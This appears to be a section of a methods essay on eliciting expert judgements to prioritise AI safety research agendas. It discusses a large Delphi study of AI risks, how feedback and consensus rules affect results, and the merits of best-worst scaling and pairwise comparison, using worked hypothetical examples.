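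### A study of 272 experts

In the largest Delphi study of AI risk so far, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The response rate is unknown for those recruited through a public form and professional networks. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

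Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. The average expert claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks, which gives about 96 raters per risk, compared with 5.2 per research area in the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Many experts therefore rated the same risks, which makes comparisons between dissimilar risks much more reliable.

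For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

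| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
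| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%: three of those in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

Asking experts for a distribution over severity levels reveals more than asking for a single score. An expert who puts 51 points on level 3 and 49 on level 4 gives a mean severity of 3.49 and no chance of catastrophe. Another who puts 10, 10, 25, 31 and 24 points on levels 1 to 5 gives the same mean, but a 24% chance of catastrophe. Ranking by the mean hides this difference. AI misalignment, where systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, was not among the top five risks by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe was about 17%, higher than that of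 false information. A funder who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should therefore rank risks by their chance of catastrophe rather than their mean severity.

The averages also hide wide disagreement, which remained after three rounds. If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, the interval in the table implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. That is larger than the average of 21.5%, and no answer can be below zero, so many experts probably answered well below the average and a minority well above it. Saeri and colleagues likewise report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

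The experts could also share an error. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Feedback from other specialists in the same area is unlikely to correct these errors. They would distort the ranking if they were larger for some risks than for others.

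### From risks to research

Besides a ranking of risks, a funder needs to know how tractable each risk is and which measures would work, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask about these. Suppose spending $10 million on one agenda would remove 1% of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, and spending the same amount on another would remove 2% of the chance from false information. The first would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.215 percentage points and the second by 0.256, so the second is the better use of the money even though it addresses the lower-ranked risk.

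The drop between the two scenarios is a poor measure of tractability. Experts had to imagine the pragmatic efforts, and nobody estimated what these would cost. Saeri and colleagues add that larger risks can fall further and that some mitigations may already be under way. The size of a risk can't fully explain its drop, since the estimated chance of catastrophe fell, in relative terms, by about 58% for competitive dynamics but only about 44% for dangerous capabilities. Even if experts see competition between developers as easier to reduce, they may have had regulation in mind, in which case the larger drop would be little evidence of the value of technical research.

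To use these results, a funder would also need estimates of the share of each risk that the next $10 million for each agenda would remove. Agent monitoring, for example, might reduce the risks from misalignment, cyberattacks and interactions between AI agents. With 40 agendas and 24 risks, there would be 960 estimates, but most would be close to zero, and specialists could make the estimates for the agendas they know. Adding up the benefits across risks would count some harm twice, because the risks overlap. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

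### Answers carried over between rounds

From the second round on, the questionnaire came filled in with each expert's earlier answers. This saved time and probably reduced dropout. But the record looks the same whether an expert reconsiders a rating and keeps it or just clicks past it, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the expert considered the feedback.

Participants can behave quite differently when they have to enter their ratings again. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, studied Delphi surveys on three kinds of surgery. Patients and health professionals rated outcomes or pieces of information from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). In the second round, they saw their old score and the group's results, and had to circle a score again. Most groups changed about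 half of their ratings, and professionals in the oesophageal cancer study changed over three quarters.

Some of those changes were probably noise, since grant reviewers often give different scores when they rescore the same summaries two weeks later. Pre-filled answers suppress this noise, but also any real changes of opinion. A survey could measure the effect by randomly giving half of the experts an empty field with their old score beside it and the other half a pre-filled field. If the first group's averages moved in a consistent direction and the second group's did not move, pre-filling would be blocking real changes of opinion.

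### What counts as consensus

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted a rating as having reached consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it (the supplement puts this second threshold at 50%). Consensus was reached on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. They conclude that experts agree most about who is extremely vulnerable and diverge on moderate cases.

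Part of this difference comes from the scale. Because 5 is the highest possible answer, the median can be 5 only if about half the answers or more are 5. A median of 3 can occur with far fewer 3s, as long as the other answers are balanced on either side.

Suppose experts' opinions are normally distributed on a scale without limits, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and each expert answers with the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If the average opinion is 5, 71% of answers equal the median and 95% are within one point of it, so the rating reaches consensus. If the average opinion is 3, the figures are 42% and 90%, and the rating fails under either version of the rule, even though the experts disagree equally in both cases. Real agreement may also be higher at the top of the scale, but we can't tell how much higher from the gap between 81% and 14%.

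The same problem would affect a list of agendas, where popular agendas would appear to have consensus and middling ones would appear controversial, even if experts disagreed about them equally. The threshold also creates sharp divisions where opinions differ only slightly. If 55% of experts choose the median, the rating meets the rule in the supplement but not the one in the main text. A funder can avoid both problems by publishing the full distribution of answers for each agenda. Ranking the agendas doesn't require a consensus label, and Saeri and colleagues did not use one for severity.

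### Two orders from one panel

The study also asked experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth here but 20th in the severity ratings.

One possible reason is that different groups answered the two questions. All experts could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity. Non-specialists may choose a risk because they often hear about it. The severity scale may also have missed what worries people about overreliance. The definition of this risk includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the scale's ten kinds of harm, which range from physical injury to loss of privacy, covers either. Finally, each person's three choices show only their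 top concerns, whereas a mean severity rating also depends on people who consider the risk minor.

To check whether the choice of people explains the gap, an analyst could count only the top-three choices of the 111 specialists. If overreliance still came about eighth, that explanation would be wrong. For a survey of agendas, it would be better to ask the same people both kinds of question and to describe harm broadly enough to cover every agenda.

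The experts' comments exposed a problem with one question that the ratings alone would not have revealed. The scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts wrote that their ratings of AI welfare reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left these ratings out of the main figures and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant.

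### Learning or conformity

Dalkey names three reasons answers converge between rounds: people think again, learn from the feedback, or feel pressure to conform. In one RAND experiment, 23 people answered twenty factual questions and received feedback before answering again. A control group of 11 answered again without receiving feedback or seeing their earlier answers. Except on two questions, the control group converged about as much as the feedback group, and its second answers were as accurate. Much of the apparent effect of feedback may therefore come from thinking about a question twice.

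Feedback still had some effect. In the group that received it, the range of the middle half of second answers fell within that of the first answers on all 20 questions, compared with 13 of 20 in the control group. But participants may have learned from the feedback or copied it.

When experts copy each other between rounds, a panel can look more reliable than it is. In the earlier example, sixteen experts with a reliability of 0.2 each had a combined reliability of 0.80. Suppose that in the second round everyone moves halfway to the group average without learning anything. The agendas' averages and ranking stay the same, but the experts' distances from the averages halve, which cuts the apparent error variance to a quarter. An analyst who treated the new answers as independent would calculate a reliability of 0.95, even though the panel would agree with another panel no more than before.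 Reliability should therefore be calculated from the first-round answers.

Learning can improve a ranking if the people who know least change their scores most. Suppose two security specialists give model-weight security a 5 and eight other experts give it a 2, for an average of 2.6. If the eight read about a recent theft and move halfway to the average, while the specialists keep their scores, the average rises to 2.84. If the specialists move halfway instead and the eight keep their scores, it falls to 2.36. The spread shrinks in both cases, so a smaller spread could mean either that the panel learned from its specialists or that the specialists gave in to the majority. Brookes and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with more expertise change their answers less, which makes the first case more likely.

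Delphi has a fairly good record on questions whose answers researchers can check. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than simple averages of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Delphi's advantage over discussion is therefore much less certain, and neither count shows how large its advantage was.

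Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods, and warned that laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original procedure. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, was much harsher, arguing that nobody should use the method until experiments had established its principles. Later experiments answer part of that criticism, but mostly for questions with a correct answer. Evidence can correct the forecasts that go into valuing an agenda, but often not the judgments about what matters.

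### What experts see between rounds

The trials by Brookes and colleagues are closer to a ranking of agendas because they concern judgments without a correct answer. In the second round, a random half of the participants saw only the scores of their own group, either patients or professionals. The others saw both groups' scores, shown separately. The table shows how often patients and professionals then agreed on whether to keep an item.

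| Survey | Own group's scores only | Both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

Agreement was higher in all three surveys when participants saw both groups' scores, which suggests that it depends partly on what the organisers choose to show. The two kinds of feedback also led participants to different decisions about whether to keep between 3% and 22% of the items, depending on the survey and group. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two random halves would differ somewhat even with identical feedback. Brookes and colleagues did not compare halves that received identical feedback, and for about a third of the items on which decisions differed, the two halves' support was less than five percentage points apart.

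Patients who saw the professionals' scores sometimes moved towards them and sometimes away. Patients gave passing blood an average of 7, and professionals gave it 5. Afterwards, 55% of the colorectal patients who had seen both scores rated it essential, against 79% of those who had seen only the patients' score, which looks like conformity or persuasion. For the number of lymph nodes removed, patients gave a 7 and professionals an 8, but support was lower among patients who had seen both scores (56% against 74%). With only about 43 patients in each half and 46 items to choose examples from, either result could be partly due to chance.

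An experiment by Meijering and Tobi, which Brookes and colleagues summarise, gives a better clue about conformity. Some participants saw only other people's reasons, and the rest also saw summary scores. Both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount, but those who saw only reasons agreed less afterwards. Seeing scores therefore seems to move people towards a common answer, while reasons can change their opinions in different directions. A funder who wants to know what the evidence supports should show the reasons first and the scores later, if at all.

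If the organisers do show scores, a separate average for each group is better than one combined average. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to help health researchers agree on which outcomes trials should measure, warns that a combined average hides differences between groups and depends on how many people from each take part. For AI safety, a natural division would be between insiders and outsiders. Outsiders would then see where insiders rate an agenda much higher than they do, and could look for the reasons.

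These reasons need careful handling because every expert reads the same summary, so any slant in it becomes an error the whole panel shares. In the example Saeri and colleagues print, the third-round feedback on AI misalignment began with an AI-written summary and listed 12 comments on the experts' reasoning, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in that risk. According to the summary, "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations, but this describes the experts who commented, not necessarily the whole panel. The full comments were also available, but that helps only the experts who read them.

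Agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind if dissenters drop out, and Brookes and colleagues cite evidence that people with minority opinions are more likely to do so. Suppose 40 of 50 experts give an agenda a 4 and ten give it a 2. If six of the ten leave, the share within one point of the median rises from 80% to 91%, enough to pass a 90% threshold. Comparing rounds using only the people who completed both would reveal this.

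### Letting experts talk between estimates

Environmental scientists often use a variant that adds discussion, called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Suppose the question is how many serious incidents involving AI agents a $10 million monitoring programme would prevent in five years. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible number, a best guess, and their confidence that the true number lies between the two limits.
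2. The experts see everyone's answers without names and discuss the evidence with a facilitator, who also clears up differences in how they understood the question.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines these, usually as a simple average.

Asking experts for the limits before the best guess encourages them to consider why the number might be very low or very high. Because second estimates are private, nobody has to agree in front of the group. The discussion groups in Dalkey's experiment with graduate students, by contrast, settled on a joint answer in the room. The median of their anonymous first guesses would have been more accurate than that joint answer, and written Delphi rounds did slightly better than discussion.

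The expert workshops run by Burgman and colleagues followed a similar sequence of private answers, discussion and private revision. Their group averages were accurate, which supports combining answers after a discussion but doesn't show how much the discussion contributed. The paired discussions of safety proposals in TASTE did not raise agreement across the panel, though agreement is a different goal from accuracy. Discussion is probably most useful when experts have different evidence or have understood the question differently, and least useful when they value different things.

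### Rounds for a survey of 40 agendas

With 50 experts, 40 agendas and two criteria, three full rounds of the invented survey would require 12,000 answers, compared with 4,000 for one round. If experts dropped out at the same rate as in the study by Saeri and colleagues, about 40 would finish.

To collect fewer answers, the organisers could ask about all 40 agendas once, then run a second round on only the ten where a changed score could affect funding or where insiders and outsiders differ most. The second round would add at most 1,000 answers. In it, experts would first see the reasons for high and low scores, then enter their new answer in an empty field. To measure conformity, the organisers could show the group's scores to a random half of the experts. If that half agreed more with each other but their averages matched the other half's, seeing the scores would have increased agreement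 without changing the ranking.

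## Best-worst scaling

Delphi rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but experts still give their final answers on a scale and still use that scale differently. Best-worst scaling avoids the scale by showing experts small sets of agendas and having them pick the best and worst in each. Finn and Louviere introduced the method in 1992, and market researchers now often call it MaxDiff.

### Six agendas in ten questions

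Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, give a design that arranges six items into ten sets of three. Each item appears in five sets, and each pair in two. They used it to ask Sydney residents about weekend trips, but it works equally well for the six agendas. Suppose Ana gives these answers.

| Set | Agendas shown | Best | Worst |
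|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluations, monitoring, security | Evaluations | Security |
| 2 | Monitoring, interpretability, theory | Monitoring | Theory |
| 3 | Interpretability, oversight, monitoring | Interpretability | Oversight |
| 4 | Oversight, evaluations, interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight |
| 5 | Monitoring, security, oversight | Monitoring | Security |
| 6 | Interpretability, security, theory | Interpretability | Theory |
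| 7 | Oversight, theory, security | Oversight | Theory |
| 8 | Evaluations, monitoring, theory | Evaluations | Theory |
| 9 | Security, evaluations, interpretability | Evaluations | Security |
| 10 | Theory, oversight, evaluations | Evaluations | Theory |

The simplest score for an agenda is the number of times Ana picked it as best minus the number of times she picked it as worst.

| Agenda | Best | Worst | Score |
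|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Oversight | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Security | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Theory | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Monitoring and interpretability tie because Ana preferred monitoring in set 2 and interpretability in set 3. If she had preferred monitoring both times, the scores would have been 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. With this design, every perfectly consistent respondent produces those six numbers in some order.

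Louviere and colleagues warn that consistent respondents can leave the middle items tied at zero, and this does apply to long lists. If an expert sees each of 40 agendas three times, a score can take only seven values, from −3 to 3, so many agendas will tie. The paper's own example uses one person's answers to a shorter list, but it miscounts those answers, which give the two middle items scores of 1 and −1.

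Larger sets yield more information per question. Suppose Ana sees a set of four and picks A as best and D as worst. We then know that she ranks A above B, C and D, and ranks B and C above D. That settles the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. In a set of five, picking the best and worst settles seven of the ten pairs.

### The choice model behind the counts

A statistical model can estimate how strongly people prefer one agenda to another. The usual one, a logit model, gives each agenda *i* a value *v*ᵢ. The chance that someone picks *i* as best and *j* as worst is

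P(*i* best, *j* worst) = exp(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*v*ₖ − *v*ₗ)

where the sum covers every possible combination of a best agenda *k* and a different worst agenda *l* in the set. If three agendas have values of 1, 0 and −1, a respondent picks the first as best and the third as worst 54% of the time. With sets of two, the formula becomes a form of the Bradley-Terry model for pairwise comparison.

An analyst estimates the values by finding those that make the observed answers most probable. Multiplying the probabilities for all the sets adds *v*ᵢ to the exponent once for each best pick of *i* and subtracts it once for each worst pick. The estimates therefore depend on the answers only through the best-minus-worst scores, and in a balanced design like Ana's, counting usually gives the same order as the model. In the travel survey, the scores had a nearly linear relationship with the estimates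 from three statistical models (R² of 0.90 to 0.99).

Counts and the logit model can disagree when some agendas appear alongside stronger competitors than others. Suppose oversight and security both have a value of 0, and each appears in three sets of three. Oversight always appears with two agendas worth 1, and security with two worth −1. On average, oversight's best-minus-worst count will be about −1.7 and security's about +1.7, although the two are equally good. The logit model takes the competitors into account and can recover the tie if oversight's competitors have also been compared with security's. Weighting the counts by how often each item appeared, as Louviere and colleagues did in a survey about academic journals, would not help here because both agendas appeared three times.

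Ana picked evaluations every time they appeared, so a higher value for evaluations always fits her answers better, and the model has no finite best estimate. Survey software usually deals with this by also using other respondents' answers, which pulls unusual opinions towards the average. Counting avoids the problem and gives evaluations a score of 5.

A consistent person's picks reveal the order of the agendas but not the distances between them. In *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, the survey software vendor Sawtooth Software nevertheless rejects the claim that the method yields only ranks. Inconsistent picks can reveal distances, because people tend to disagree more often about agendas that are close in value. In *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, Mohammad and Kiritchenko therefore advise against judging the method by ordinary agreement between people, and recommend comparing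 the scores from two halves of the data instead. But if all 50 experts think evaluations are slightly better than monitoring, the model will put the two far apart, because it infers a large difference from frequent agreement.

### What the choices remove

Leniency cannot affect the picks. If Ben scores every agenda one point lower, his order stays the same, and so do his best and worst agendas in each set. The same goes for a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale and for one who uses only its ends. A rater who likes every agenda still has to name a worst one, and each rater's scores sum to zero, so nobody gains influence by answering more extremely.

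Under best-worst scaling, interpretability specialists can still favor their own field by picking interpretability as best whenever it appears. Examples in the survey no longer matter if they only change how people use a rating scale, but an example that reminds experts of arguments for monitoring could still raise monitoring above other agendas. Forced choices also make experts judge agendas they don't know, unless the survey lets them skip a set or remove unfamiliar agendas beforehand.

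Unlike ratings, best-worst picks can't show whether any agenda deserves funding. Louviere and colleagues give the example of asking someone to choose the best national leader from Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin. The respondent can answer, but probably thinks none of them was good.

Anchored versions of the method add a fixed reference point (unrelated to the anchoring bias discussed earlier). After each set, the survey could ask whether all, some or none of the agendas are worth $10 million. Suppose Ana answers "none" for set 7 and "some" for the other nine. Oversight, theory and security, the agendas in set 7, are then below her threshold. Monitoring must be above it, because she thinks something in set 5 is worth funding and monitoring is the only agenda there that she hasn't ruled out. The same reasoning applies to interpretability in set 6 and evaluations in set 10. Her answers to one extra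 question per set therefore show which three agendas she would fund and which three she would not.

But this lets leniency affect the answers again. If Ben makes the same picks but answers "none" for the five sets without evaluations, only evaluations pass his threshold. He may have stricter standards, or he may expect less from the other agendas. Leniency still doesn't affect the order of the agendas, so a funder could trust the order more than the threshold. Another option is to put a reference choice in every set, such as giving the money to an existing programme. Louviere and colleagues suggested something similar in 2013 but knew of nobody who had tried it.

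### Tests against rating scales

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* is the largest direct test here. Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked online workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. For the best-worst version, the researchers made 6,414 random sets of four terms, and ten workers judged each set, so both methods used about 64,000 answers. Workers who rated a term twice gave it a different score 37% of the time.

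Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, each half of the rating data would have needed about 26 ratings per term instead of ten to reach 0.98. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers for every term on the list, 30% as many as ratings needed.

That saving is less impressive when we count the work in each answer, because a best-worst answer requires reading four terms and making two picks. By the time the methods tied, workers had read each term 12 times on average in the best-worst version and 10 times in the rating version. They had made six best-worst picks per term, compared with ten ratings.

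The 0.98 is probably also somewhat too high. Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the answers to each set between the two halves, so both halves contained the same sets. A word that happened to appear with very positive words would get a lower score in both halves, and this shared error would count as agreement. A stricter test would give each half its own sets.

The advantage was larger for phrases that are harder to judge. For phrases containing a negation, reliability was 0.91 with best-worst scaling and 0.78 with ratings. For the 83 of these phrases that were positive, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Phrases in such a small group differ little from each other, which lowers reliability for both methods, but much less for best-worst scaling. This is the most encouraging result for research agendas, which are also hard to judge and, if experts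 have already filtered the list, probably close in value.

In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) had online participants judge photographs of faces twice, several days apart. Some rated each face from 1 to 9, and others picked the most and least distinctive or trustworthy face from sets of five or six.

| Judgment | People | Same person, two sessions: best-worst | Same person, two sessions: ratings | Group of eight: best-worst | Group of eight: ratings |
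|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness, 30 faces | 332 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Trustworthiness, 31 faces | 202 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gain for individuals is clear, but the comparison is again biased towards best-worst scaling, because participants rated each face only once per session, while those making choices saw each face five or six times. If people had rated each face twice per session with independent errors, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the reliability of their averages would have been 0.69 and 0.77, about the same as for best-worst scaling.

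Best-worst scaling had a small advantage for group averages, which matter more to a funder. Averages from eight people making best-worst choices were about as reliable as averages from ten or eleven people giving ratings. Children aged five and six also judged faces more consistently with best-worst choices, but when adults did the same task, their group averages were slightly more reliable with ratings (0.98 against 0.95).

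Differences in leniency between raters may explain why the gain was larger for words than for faces. Every participant in the rating groups rated every face, so leniency could not change the order of the faces. Online workers probably rated different selections of words, so a word that happened to get severe raters would have scored lower. Respondents to the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues also rated different agendas from one another.

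### From words and faces to research agendas

Research agendas are harder to compare than words or faces, which a person can judge within seconds and without special knowledge. Each agenda may need a paragraph of description, and an expert who has to keep four paragraphs in mind while choosing may pick the most familiar name instead. It would help to show short titles, with the full description one click away, and to let experts read all the descriptions before they start.

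The journal survey by Louviere and colleagues is closer to a survey of research agendas. They asked 529 marketing academics about 73 journals, but each respondent judged only nine, in 12 sets of three. Respondents from North America, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand ranked the journals similarly. The survey shows that experts can use the method on a long list of complex items, but it did not collect ratings for comparison.

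Better use of the scale also won't resolve disagreements about the research itself. In TASTE, the safety researchers agreed little even on which proposals for the same question were better. Each comparison used two scores from the same person, so leniency could not have caused the disagreement. Picking a best and a worst proposal would only have forced the researchers to break ties.

### Ranking environmental research questions

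Environmental scientists have used best-worst scaling on long lists of research questions since at least *Scientists' prioritization of global coastal research questions* (Rudd and Lawton, 2013). The closest match to the invented survey is *Policymakers' and Scientists' Ranks of Research Priorities for Resource-Management Policy* (Rudd and Fleishman, 2014), which covers exactly 40 questions. Each respondent saw 24 random sets of four questions and picked from each set the questions whose answers would be most and least useful for US natural resource policy. Each question appeared 2.4 times per person on average. The survey had 602 complete responses and 884 partial ones.

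Rudd and Fleishman converted the answers into each question's chance of being picked as most useful out of all 40. Random answers would give every question 2.5%. The top question, about how much water people and ecosystems will need over the next century, got 5.3%, and the bottom one, about breeding wild species in captivity, got 0.5%. Questions ranked second to eighth formed a separate group, with 4.5% to 3.8%, and those ranked 15th to 21st were indistinguishable from the average. A question with 4% has twice the chance of being picked as one with 2%. Rudd and Fleishman describe it as twice as important to respondents, but answering it wouldn't necessarily bring twice the benefit.

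They found no significant difference between 279 scientists and 186 policymakers (p = 0.11), but the test provides little evidence about whether the two groups agree on the top priorities. To compare the groups, they sorted respondents into eight clusters with similar priorities. They first removed 33 of the 40 questions because people's answers to them were correlated in ways the clustering method doesn't allow, and six of the remaining seven ranked 25th or lower. In *Ocean research priorities*, Mason, Rudd and Crowder (2017) did find differences in the United States, where scientists favoured ocean acidification and marine protected areas, while policymakers favoured habitat restoration, the accidental catch of other species, and precaution.

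Rudd and Fleishman also let respondents propose replacements for the questions they ranked lowest. Of 193 suggestions, 60 covered something the original list did not. A survey of agendas could do the same, because best-worst scaling alone does not show which agendas are missing from the list.

Rudd's *Scientists' perspectives on global ocean research priorities* (2014) is a much larger study. It reduced 657 questions from earlier exercises to 67, and 2,187 scientists completed 36 sets of four questions. Even with so many respondents, only ten of the 66 pairs of neighbouring ranks differed at the 1% significance level, and none of those ten lay between 10th and 42nd place. A panel of 50 experts would therefore have little basis for funding the agenda it ranked 14th over the one it ranked 15th.

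Physical and ecological scientists shared seven of their top ten questions, but only one of these was also in the social scientists' top ten. Social scientists made up about 7% of the sample, so their preferences barely affected the overall order. The question of how marine protected areas affect people ranked tenth among social scientists and 45th overall. Best-worst scaling gives every respondent about equal influence, so a large group can outvote a small one, as it can with ratings.

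A single question's rank can also vary widely between surveys. Ocean acidification ranked second among 592 coastal scientists in the 2013 survey, 20th of 40 in the US resource survey and third of 67 in the global ocean survey. Rudd and Fleishman suggest that US resource managers associate it mainly with coral reefs elsewhere in the world. The surveys also used different lists and asked about different goals, so the differences in rank can't be attributed to the panels alone.

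Best-worst scaling can help identify people who answer at random, because their answers will contradict each other. Rudd calculated a consistency score for each respondent and compared it with the scores of simulated people who answered randomly. Of the 2,187 scientists, 55 fell within the range expected from random answers. But people who misunderstand the questions can also score low, and Rudd notes that some respondents may have struggled with technical English. Excluding everyone with a low score could therefore bias the panel.

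### Forty agendas and fifty experts

No published survey of AI safety agendas appears to have used best-worst scaling. AI researchers have mainly used the method to label data. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for example, collected 718 human comparisons of sentences in sets of four to measure how strongly each sentence praised someone.

In the invented survey, showing each of the 40 agendas three times in sets of four takes 40 × 3 / 4 = 30 sets per expert. Each expert picks the best and worst agenda in every set, making 60 picks. Across 50 experts, that is 1,500 sets and 3,000 picks. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), which used the method to rank memes, cites a guideline of three to five appearances per item, or 30 to 50 sets per expert here. Asking about importance and tractability separately would double these numbers.

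The median respondent in the global ocean survey took 50 minutes to complete 36 sets and some other questions. At that pace, 30 sets would take about 42 minutes for one criterion and almost an hour and a half for both. Rudd calls the 36 sets arduous and thinks they contributed to the 1,425 incomplete responses. Sawtooth Software estimates that best-worst scaling can take about three times as long as ratings.

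A funder who needs only a group ranking can ask each expert fewer questions. Ten sets of four are enough to show an expert all 40 agendas once, so 50 experts would see each agenda 50 times in total. Each expert should get different random sets, so that no agenda is always compared with the same strong alternatives.

This shorter version would not necessarily be more reliable than ratings. Suppose experts' opinions are normally distributed and the reliability of one rater is 0.2. If all 50 experts rated all 40 agendas, the ranking's reliability would be 0.93, as calculated earlier. If none of the raters' error came from how they use the scale, a rough calculation gives best-worst scaling a reliability of about 0.90 with 30 sets per expert and 0.86 with ten. These figures are lower than for ratings because best-worst picks don't record how much better one agenda is than another.

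To match the ratings, best-worst scaling would have to remove a little over a quarter of the raters' error with 30 sets, or almost 60% with ten. Removing differences in leniency doesn't help with this when everyone rates every agenda. Best-worst scaling is more useful when experts cover different parts of the list, as in the 2025 survey, or when most ratings are near the top of the scale. In the first case, the sets should mix agendas from different fields, and the analyst should use the logit model instead of simple counts.

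## Pairwise comparison

In pairwise comparison, experts choose between two agendas at a time. The question is easier to read than a best-worst set, and leniency again can't affect the answer, but each answer gives the order of only one pair of agendas, compared with five for a best-worst set.

### From win rates to a scale

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn such choices into distances on a scale. In his model, each agenda has a fixed value, but an expert's impression of it varies from one judgment to the next, and the expert picks whichever agenda makes the better impression at the time. The better agenda nearly always wins when the two are far apart in value but often loses when they are close, so its win rate shows how far apart they are relative to how much the impressions vary.

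In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, impressions are normally distributed with the same spread for every agenda. As *Scale Separation Reliability* explains, replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If agendas *i* and *j* have values *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*a*ᵢ) / (exp(*a*ᵢ) + exp(*a*ⱼ))

The difference between two agendas' values is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other in a comparison. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the difference is ln 3 = 1.10. Because differences add up, the analyst can predict one win rate from two others and test the prediction. If evaluations beat monitoring 75% of the time and monitoring beats oversight 75% of the time, evaluations should beat oversight 90% of the time, because the odds multiply to 9 to 1.

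Suppose 20 experts compare three of the six agendas.

| Pair | Wins | Difference from this pair alone | Fitted difference | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations over monitoring | 15 of 20 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Monitoring over interpretability | 12 of 20 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Evaluations over interpretability | 15 of 20 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 78% |

The answers are slightly inconsistent, because 1.10 and 0.41 add up to 1.50, not 1.10. The best estimates are the values at which each agenda's expected number of wins equals its actual number (30 for evaluations, 17 for monitoring and 13 for interpretability). Software finds them by starting with equal values and adjusting them until the wins match. If monitoring is set at 0, evaluations get 0.96 and interpretability gets −0.29.

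As with best-worst scaling, simple counts give the same order as the model unless some agendas have faced stronger opponents than others.

### Cycles

Suppose Ana prefers monitoring to interpretability, interpretability to oversight, and oversight to monitoring. No ranking fits these three answers. She may see the agendas as nearly equal, so small changes in her impressions decide each answer. Or she may be switching criteria, for example by judging one pair on tractability and another on importance.

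If she has judged every pair, her cycles are easy to count. In any group of three agendas without a cycle, exactly one agenda beats both of the others. An agenda with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 groups, so with *n* agendas,

cycles = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*s* − 1)/2

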